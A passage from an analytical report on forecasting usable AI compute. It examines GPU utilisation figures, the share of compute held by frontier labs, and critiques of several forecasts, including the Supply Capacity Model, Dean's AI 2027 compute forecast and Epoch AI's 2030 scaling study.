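| 5%, Cast AI | GPUs rented from Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Average "GPU utilization" | Sells software to reduce the waste |
| Under 10%, Midha | xAI's GPUs | "GPU utilisation", which Huxiu treats as MFU | Runs an AI infrastructure company |
| Over 95%, Wongpanich and colleagues | Google's TPUs for internal work | Time in which jobs have all their chips | Mostly Google employees |

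Of the two low figures, only Cast AI's comes from a broad set of measurements. The sample was 23,000 clusters (Knowles, 2026, *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters*). (Kubernetes is software that distributes programs across a group of servers.) All belonged to organisations that later turned on Cast AI's automation. Companies with well-run clusters have less reason to buy such a product, so the sample probably over-represents wasteful clusters.

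Average utilisation over clusters can also differ greatly from the average over GPUs. If 99 clusters with 10 GPUs each run at 5% and one with 10,000 GPUs runs at 50%, the average is 5.5% over clusters but 46% over GPUs. Cast AI found a cluster of 136 H200s that sustained 49%.

The term doesn't always mean the same thing. In another part of the report, "GPU utilization" starts at around 100% and rises to 200–300% after several programs begin sharing each GPU. That can't be the same measure as the 5%. It seems to compare the number of GPUs that programs request with the number the company has rented.

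Low utilisation in small deployments is still plausible, because companies often give each model its own GPU even if requests are rare. Cast AI describes an e-learning company, ALLEN Digital, that ran seven models this way and cut its costs by more than 70% with GPU sharing, smaller servers and cheaper interruptible rentals. This is a vendor's success story, but the mechanism makes sense, although it isn't evidence about the fleets of Google or OpenAI.

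Huxiu's 90% rests on a different mistake, treating a low MFU as a sign of idle chips. Every chip in a cluster can be busy all day at an MFU of 10%. Huxiu reasons that a $500 million cluster with an MFU of 10% delivers only $50 million worth of compute while the other $450 million runs idle. Tom's Hardware similarly describes xAI's 11% as 89% of the computing power "going to waste". By that logic, a company at 40%, which Tom's Hardware treats as good, wastes 60%.

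### Who uses the rest of the world's compute

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* found that users other than frontier labs hold most of the world's AI compute. Huxiu also cites it, but takes it to mean that companies buy compute much faster than they use it and keep a lot of it idle or in reserve.

Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100e for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. If chips take one quarter to deploy, about 16 million H100e were operational worldwide, and the five had 38% of them. If chips take two quarters, the total falls to 12 million and the five's share rises to 51%, so whether the "most" in the title holds depends on the assumed lag.

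Some of the remaining compute belongs to the same parent companies. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses using its Gemini models. Meta uses many of its GPUs to choose which posts and advertisements to show, and outside estimates put this use at around half of its compute in mid-2025. Epoch AI suggests that smaller language-model developers, companies running open models, and work on video, biology and robotics account for much of the rest, though it doesn't attempt a full breakdown.

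Epoch AI counted the chips each developer had access to but didn't measure how much they were used, so its estimate doesn't rule out idle chips at the labs or elsewhere. But Epoch AI also reports that GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which would be surprising if more than half of the world's AI chips were idle.

### When low utilisation is not waste

Even for a single busy chip, FLOP utilisation may be the wrong measure of waste. In the example with 60 conversations, the H100 reads from memory at full speed while using 4% of its peak arithmetic speed. A chip with a tenth as many arithmetic units could generate the answers just as fast. On this view, calling the other 96% "unused" is misleading, because the limit on memory speed means it was never available for generating text.

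That objection is largely right, but it holds only if the memory is busy. When Wang and colleagues ran Bagpiper one request at a time, it generated 53 tokens per second. Fetching 16 gigabytes for each token comes to about 840 gigabytes per second, a quarter of the H100's memory speed. Most of the chip's memory speed and arithmetic capacity went unused, and better software could have recovered some of both.

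Some of the spare arithmetic capacity can also be used for work that needs little extra data from memory, such as reading other users' prompts. Wang and colleagues tested another use, a technique that improves generated audio by running each request twice, with and without its prompt, and combining the results. MFU rose from 8% to 12.8%, but the chip generated 20% fewer tokens per second. An operator tracking only MFU would have recorded a large improvement even if users heard no difference.

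Idle chips can take on any job that suits them, as those in Colossus 1 did, but idle arithmetic units inside a busy chip can do only a few kinds of work. The fleet in the earlier example had a utilisation of 12%, leaving 88% of its peak throughput unused. If its owner filled every idle hour with work at each pool's existing MFU, utilisation would rise to about 17%. Raising it much further would require better software, different chips or a different mix of work.

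## Combining the limits into one forecast

Fleet utilisation is the last number a forecast needs. The usual way to combine it with the others is:

Usable compute = smallest of (chip stock, power limit, data-center limit, capital limit) × peak FLOP/s × seconds in the period × utilisation

All four limits are numbers of H100e on the same date.

### Why limits and losses combine differently

A chip needs electricity, a building and a buyer, and in the short run a surplus of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. An online teaching calculator from Stanford compares this to Liebig's law of the minimum, the rule that the scarcest nutrient limits a plant's growth. Utilisation still multiplies the minimum set by these limits, because it applies to every chip that runs.

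Multiplying the shortfalls as well would make the total too low, and the result would depend on how many factors the analyst splits a shortage into. If grid connections, transformers and switchgear are each sufficient for 90% of the chips, 90% can run, but multiplying them as three separate factors gives 73%.

Multiplying the limits can be roughly right for chips that are already spread over many sites. Suppose 20% of chips lack power and 10% lack cooling. If all the chips without cooling also lack power, 80% can run. If the shortages are at different sites, 70% can run. If the shortages are unrelated, the expected share is 72%, the product of 80% and 90%. In a forecast several years ahead, buyers have time to order fewer chips or build elsewhere, so the minimum of the limits is usually a better guide.

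Stanford's calculator takes the minimum of the inputs' growth rates instead of their quantities. By default, it assumes that chip production grows 45% a year, network speed 35%, memory speed 28% and energy 15%, so it forecasts 15% growth in total supply. But the slowest-growing input isn't necessarily the scarcest. If there were enough power for three times as many chips as exist, and chips and power grew at those rates, power wouldn't become the limit for almost five years. Stanford calls the calculator a "pedagogical toy" and acknowledges that the inputs depend on one another.

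### A specimen model

*Supply Capacity Model*, from the AI Economy Timelines project, follows the standard structure and includes enough numbers for others to check it. An automated pipeline wrote it in May 2026, and nearly a fifth of its assumptions are round-number placeholders, so it is useful here as an example of that structure rather than as an authoritative source.

The model follows four scenarios to 2040:

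| Scenario | Usable compute in 2040 (FLOP) | Average growth per year | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.65 × 10³¹ | 46% | Capital until 2036, then chips |
| More capital | 2.89 × 10³¹ | 50% | Mostly chips until 2027, capital until 2034, then chips |
| Fewer chips | 6.5 × 10³⁰ | 38% | Capital until 2026, then chips |
| Less power and data-center space | 6.6 × 10³⁰ | 39% | Capital until 2026, then data centers |

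The averages don't show how sharply growth slows. In the baseline, usable compute grows 2.6-fold in 2025 but only about 27% a year in the late 2030s.

Each sensitivity test changes one input in every year and keeps the rest of the baseline the same. Halving either chip shipments or capital spending cuts usable compute in 2040 to about 55% of the baseline. Doubling shipments raises it by about half, and doubling capital spending raises it by about 40%. Halving the power supply lowers it by 15%, but doubling the power supply doesn't increase it.

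The result for extra capital conflicts with the model's structure. The forecast is the minimum of the limits, and chips are the binding constraint from 2037, so doubling the money should add nothing in 2040. Perhaps the pipeline also lets spending increase chip shipments, but according to its documentation, it calculates the limits independently.

The data-center limit isn't really separate from the power limit either, because the pipeline calculates both from the same megawatts. It then multiplies the data-center limit by a "packing efficiency" that allows for cooling, space, transformers and permits. This factor is 1 in three scenarios and falls to 0.65 by 2040 in the fourth. Data centers are a binding limit in that fourth scenario, while power isn't in any, mostly because the pipeline applies the factor to data centers and not to power.

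Dividing the baseline's usable compute by the peak output of its stock reveals the utilisation it assumes:

| Year | Stock (H100e) | Usable compute (FLOP) | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.18 million | 3.97 × 10²⁸ | 40% |
| 2025 | 8.62 million | 1.05 × 10²⁹ | 39% |
| 2030 | 118 million | 1.35 × 10³⁰ | 37% |
| 2035 | 430 million | 4.93 × 10³⁰ | 37% |
| 2040 | 959 million | 1.65 × 10³¹ | 55% |

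The pipeline interpolates linearly between its assumptions for 2030 and 2040, so utilisation in 2035 should be about 46%. The tables contradict each other somewhere. At 37% utilisation, usable compute in 2040 would be 1.1 × 10³¹, a third lower. The scenario with fewer chips implies 45% utilisation even in 2024, although there is no reason for the scenarios to differ for a year that was already over.

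The baseline's stock for 2025 is a more serious problem. Capital supposedly limits it to 8.6 million H100e, but Epoch AI estimates that buyers had bought about 20 million by the end of that year, more than twice that limit.

The model's chip price probably explains most of the gap. It puts the upfront cost of an H100e at $13,200 per year of use, or $66,000 over a five-year life. Dividing the model's 2024 capital spending of $210 billion by $66,000 gives 3.18 million, exactly its stock for that year. So the model seems to count only the chips bought with 2024's money, and to price them at about twice the $32,000 per H100e that Epoch AI's cost estimates imply with everything included. The conclusion that capital is the tightest limit until 2036 depends on this price.

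### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean wrote *Compute Forecast* in April 2025 to support AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies largely automate their own research during 2027. The forecast starts with the output of chip factories, measured by silicon area, which Dean expected to grow 1.65-fold a year. Dean also expected the speed of each unit of area to grow 1.35-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives about 2.2-fold annual growth in computing power.

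Dean chose 1.65 by looking for the part of production that most limited output. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, had plenty of capacity to make the processors themselves. The limits were the supply of high-bandwidth memory and the capacity for advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) confirms that these two were the bottlenecks in 2025.

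The table compares both forecasts with Epoch AI's count of chips sold. The 2024 count is the sum of the quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's chip production data, and the 2026 figure is extrapolated from sales growth.

| End of year | *Supply Capacity Model* | Dean | Chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.2 million | 8.5 million | 6.9 million |
| 2025 | 8.6 million | 18 million | 20 million |
| 2026 | 18 million | 40 million | About 45 million |
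| 2027 | 31 million | 100 million | – |

Dean's figure for 2025 was only 10% too low, partly by luck, because two errors offset each other. Dean overestimated the starting stock but expected it to double in 2025, and it nearly tripled. The forecast of 100 million H100e for 2027 still looks reachable. If sales grow 2.5-fold again in 2027, they will add more than 60 million H100e to the 45 million.

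The forecast also did well on the leading AI company, which Dean based on OpenAI. It predicted that the company would have an average of 1 million H100e in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI grew from about 0.39 million to 1.74 million during the year, which averages 0.9 million if the percentage growth rate was steady. For 2026, Dean projected $40 billion in compute costs. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending in the third quarter at an annual rate close to $40 billion.

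Dean was much further off on power. The forecast was that all AI data centers would need 15 GW in 2025, half the 30 GW that Epoch AI estimates for the chips sold by the end of that year. Dean assumed 750 W of facility power per H100e for 2025, but even a GB200 needs about 990 W per H100e at a site with a peak PUE of 1.2. This error didn't affect the chip forecast, because Dean calculated power from the number of chips and didn't use it as a limit. In a model that takes the lowest limit as its forecast, the same error would have doubled the number of chips that the available power could support, and could have hidden a power shortage.

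Dean also uses several values for utilisation. One chart assumes 40% MFU, but the table of the leading company's yearly compute uses 30%. Notes elsewhere give 35% for pretraining and 20% for post-training, the later stage that improves a model's reasoning and behaviour. For serving users, Dean assumes 10%. These lower values fit measurements from real clusters better than a single 40%.

Dean's forecast of the stock was good, but the forecast of the largest training run seems to have been too high. Dean expected a run of 10²⁷ FLOP by May 2025 and one of 4 × 10²⁷ by February 2026. The largest run known to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Companies may have done larger runs without disclosing them, but they have also used a lot of compute for experiments and serving users. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, estimates that progress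 has been about 65% as fast as predicted and forecasts slower growth in training compute. The 65% figure covers AI progress in general, so it isn't evidence against Dean's chip forecast.

### Epoch AI's study of 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* (2024) asks how large a single training run could be by the end of the decade. For each of four limits, it calculates the largest run that the limit would allow:

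| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the delay in each step of training. The steps have to happen in sequence, so even with unlimited chips, a very large run couldn't finish in a reasonable time. Epoch AI concludes that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is probably feasible under all the limits combined. Power is most likely to be the first limit reached, followed by chips.

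The power estimate shows how minimums and products can both belong in one calculation. Epoch AI expected US data center capacity to grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030 and other computing to need 60 GW, which leaves 30 GW for AI. The best-equipped company might have 33% of that and devote 80% of its share to one run:

30 GW × 0.33 × 0.80 ≈ 8 GW

Multiplying the percentages is correct because each is a share of what the previous step left. Epoch AI then compares a training run spread over many sites with one at a single campus and takes the larger, since a developer can choose between them. When a run must meet several limits at once, the lowest limit determines its maximum size.

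Uncertainty about the limits tends to lower the expected minimum. Suppose power and chips could each support either 80 or 120 units with equal probability, an average of 100 each. If the two are independent, both are 120 only a quarter of the time, so the lower limit averages 90. If they always rise and fall together, it averages 100. Epoch AI assumes a correlation of 0.5 between growth in data center power and growth in GPU production, because heavy investment in one usually comes with investment in the other. A forecaster who uses only a best guess for each limit will therefore get a somewhat optimistic total.

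So far, the study's power forecast looks low. It projected that AI capacity in the United States would grow about 47% a year, from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. If the United States has about half of the world's AI capacity, as Epoch AI later assumed, its share of the 30 GW needed to run all chips sold by the end of 2025 would be about 15 GW. Subtracting cooling and the chips not yet switched on leaves almost 9 GW. The study also projected campuses of 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and Amazon's New Carlisle campus has already passed 1 GW.

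The chip projection has held up well. Epoch AI expected GPU production to grow 30–100% a year and performance per chip to grow 44% a year, for a combined growth of 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Sales of new computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, although Epoch AI sees weak signs of a further slowdown.

Training runs are harder to judge. The study started from runs of about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 and fourfold yearly growth, which would give 2 × 10²⁶ in 2025 and 8 × 10²⁶ in 2026. Grok 4's training compute falls between those two figures. The study estimated only what would be feasible, so smaller runs wouldn't refute it. *AI in 2030*, a later Epoch AI report, still describes it as feasible for the trends in compute, investment and energy to continue until 2030.

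*Supply Capacity Model* misapplies two of the study's figures. It attributes its ample power supply to a 24-fold improvement in efficiency by 2030. In the study, that figure is the product of chips that do 4 times as much per watt, a factor of 2 from moving to 8-bit numbers, and training runs that last 3 times as long. Only the factor of 4 belongs in a power limit. A longer run spreads the same work over more time, and neither that nor changing the number format lets a megawatt run more chips.

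This leaves much less spare power than there appears to be in the model. The model's baseline for 2030 has 80 GW for 118 million H100e, or about 680 W each. The average chip would have to be nearly 1.5 times as efficient as a GB200, which is plausible but not certain.

The other borrowed figure is 100 million H100e, which the model uses as a guide to the world's whole stock in 2030, but in the study it is the number available for one training run. Under the study's assumption that a single run can use about 26% of all chips, the world would have about 385 million. If sales keep growing at their recent rate, the world's stock would pass the baseline's 118 million around the end of 2027.

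### An estimate for 2025

A rough estimate of the world's usable compute in 2025 can start from the 15 million H100e that Epoch AI counted in January 2026. The estimate needs no separate reduction for money, because these chips have already been sold, or for power, because the deployment lag accounts for chips waiting for electricity.

| Step | Factor | FLOP remaining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips at their 16-bit peak for a full year | – | 4.7 × 10²⁹ | Estimated from sales |
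| Average stock during the year | 0.58 | 2.7 × 10²⁹ | Calculated from measured sales growth |
| One-quarter deployment lag | 0.74 | 2.0 × 10²⁹ | Assumed, with some support from company reports |
| Hours in use | 0.70 | 1.4 × 10²⁹ | Assumed |
| MFU while in use | 0.35 | 4.9 × 10²⁸ | Assumed, since measurements cover only particular jobs |

About a tenth of the ceiling remains, or 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The year-average factor is the most reliable input. It ranges only from 0.63 to 0.54 across Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth, 2.7- to 4.1-fold a year. MFU is the least reliable, and 35% is probably too high for a fleet that spends half its compute on inference. Using the example fleet's 12% utilisation, which includes idle hours, would lower the total to 2.4 × 10²⁸.

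A range should also allow for the later count of 20 million H100e. These are plausible low and high values for the uncertain inputs:

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 15 million H100e | 20 million H100e |
| Share of sold chips running | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Hours in use | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| MFU while in use | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Setting every input to its low value gives 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and setting every input to its high value gives 1.1 × 10²⁹. If the errors are independent, the inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so a range of about 2 × 10²⁸ to 7 × 10²⁸ is more reasonable. The estimate of 5 × 10²⁸ is in the upper half of that range because it is based on a generous MFU.

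*Supply Capacity Model* gives 1.05 × 10²⁹ for the same year, about twice as much, despite its low chip count. Its 8.6 million H100e is too low for a year-end stock but reasonable as a working average, because it matches the average number that would have been running during 2025 if buyers had 20 million by December and chips took one quarter to deploy. The model's main error for that year is therefore in utilisation, because it applies 39% to every hour of the year and makes no allowance for idle chips.

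Grok 4's training compute was about 1% of the 5 × 10²⁸. *Supply Capacity Model* guesses that the largest run in 2024 took 5–10% of the world's usable compute, which seems too high. While their share is small, training runs can grow faster than the total supply of usable compute. If runs grew fourfold a year and usable compute grew 2.5-fold, the largest run's share would take about seven years to rise from 1% to 26%.

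That also helps explain why the model's 46% yearly growth is so much slower than the roughly sixfold growth cited for past training runs. Those runs were taking a growing share of the world's compute. If their growth continued to 2040, a single run would eventually use more compute than the world has.

### How the reductions affect growth

Like a constant deployment lag, a reduction by a constant factor leaves the growth rate unchanged but delays when usable compute reaches any given level. A tenfold reduction is equivalent to a delay of 23 months if compute grows 3.3-fold a year, or 30 months if it grows 2.5-fold a year.

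The growth rate of usable compute changes only when one of the factors changes. In the last five years of *Supply Capacity Model*'s baseline, the stock grows about 17% a year, but usable compute grows 27% a year because of an unexplained jump in utilisation.

The growth rate of usable compute also changes when a different limit becomes binding. Suppose AI power capacity grows 58% a year, as in EPRI and Epoch AI's joint forecast, and chips do 28% more computation per watt each year. The amount of compute that the available power can run then roughly doubles each year. While power is plentiful, usable compute can keep growing 2.5-fold a year with chip sales. Once chips need all the available power, growth falls to twofold a year, even if factories keep increasing their output as fast as before.

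Better utilisation can make up for a large shortage of chips. Raising MFU from the 11% reported for xAI to 40% would multiply the useful work from the same chips by 3.6. The world's stock of compute takes 13 months to grow that much if it grows 3.3-fold a year, and 17 months if it grows 2.5-fold. But a company can make this gain only once. Going from 40% to an unattainable 100% would equal only nine more months of growth at the faster rate.

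Power shortages reduce compute less than they reduce the number of running chips, provided owners switch off the least efficient chips first. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and 100,000 GB200s. By Epoch AI's power figures, they need 354 MW of IT power and provide 353,000 H100e. If the site loses 20% of its power, its owner can respond in different ways:

| Chips switched off | Fall in number of chips | Fall in compute |
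|---|---|---|
| 49,000 H100s | 24% | 14% |
| 34,000 GB200s | 17% | 24% |

A model that converts power into compute at the fleet's average efficiency would predict a 20% fall in compute. Owners can lose less than that by switching off the old chips first, which raises the average efficiency of the rest. They can't always do this, because a customer may have rented the H100s on a long contract, or the site that loses power may contain only GB200s.
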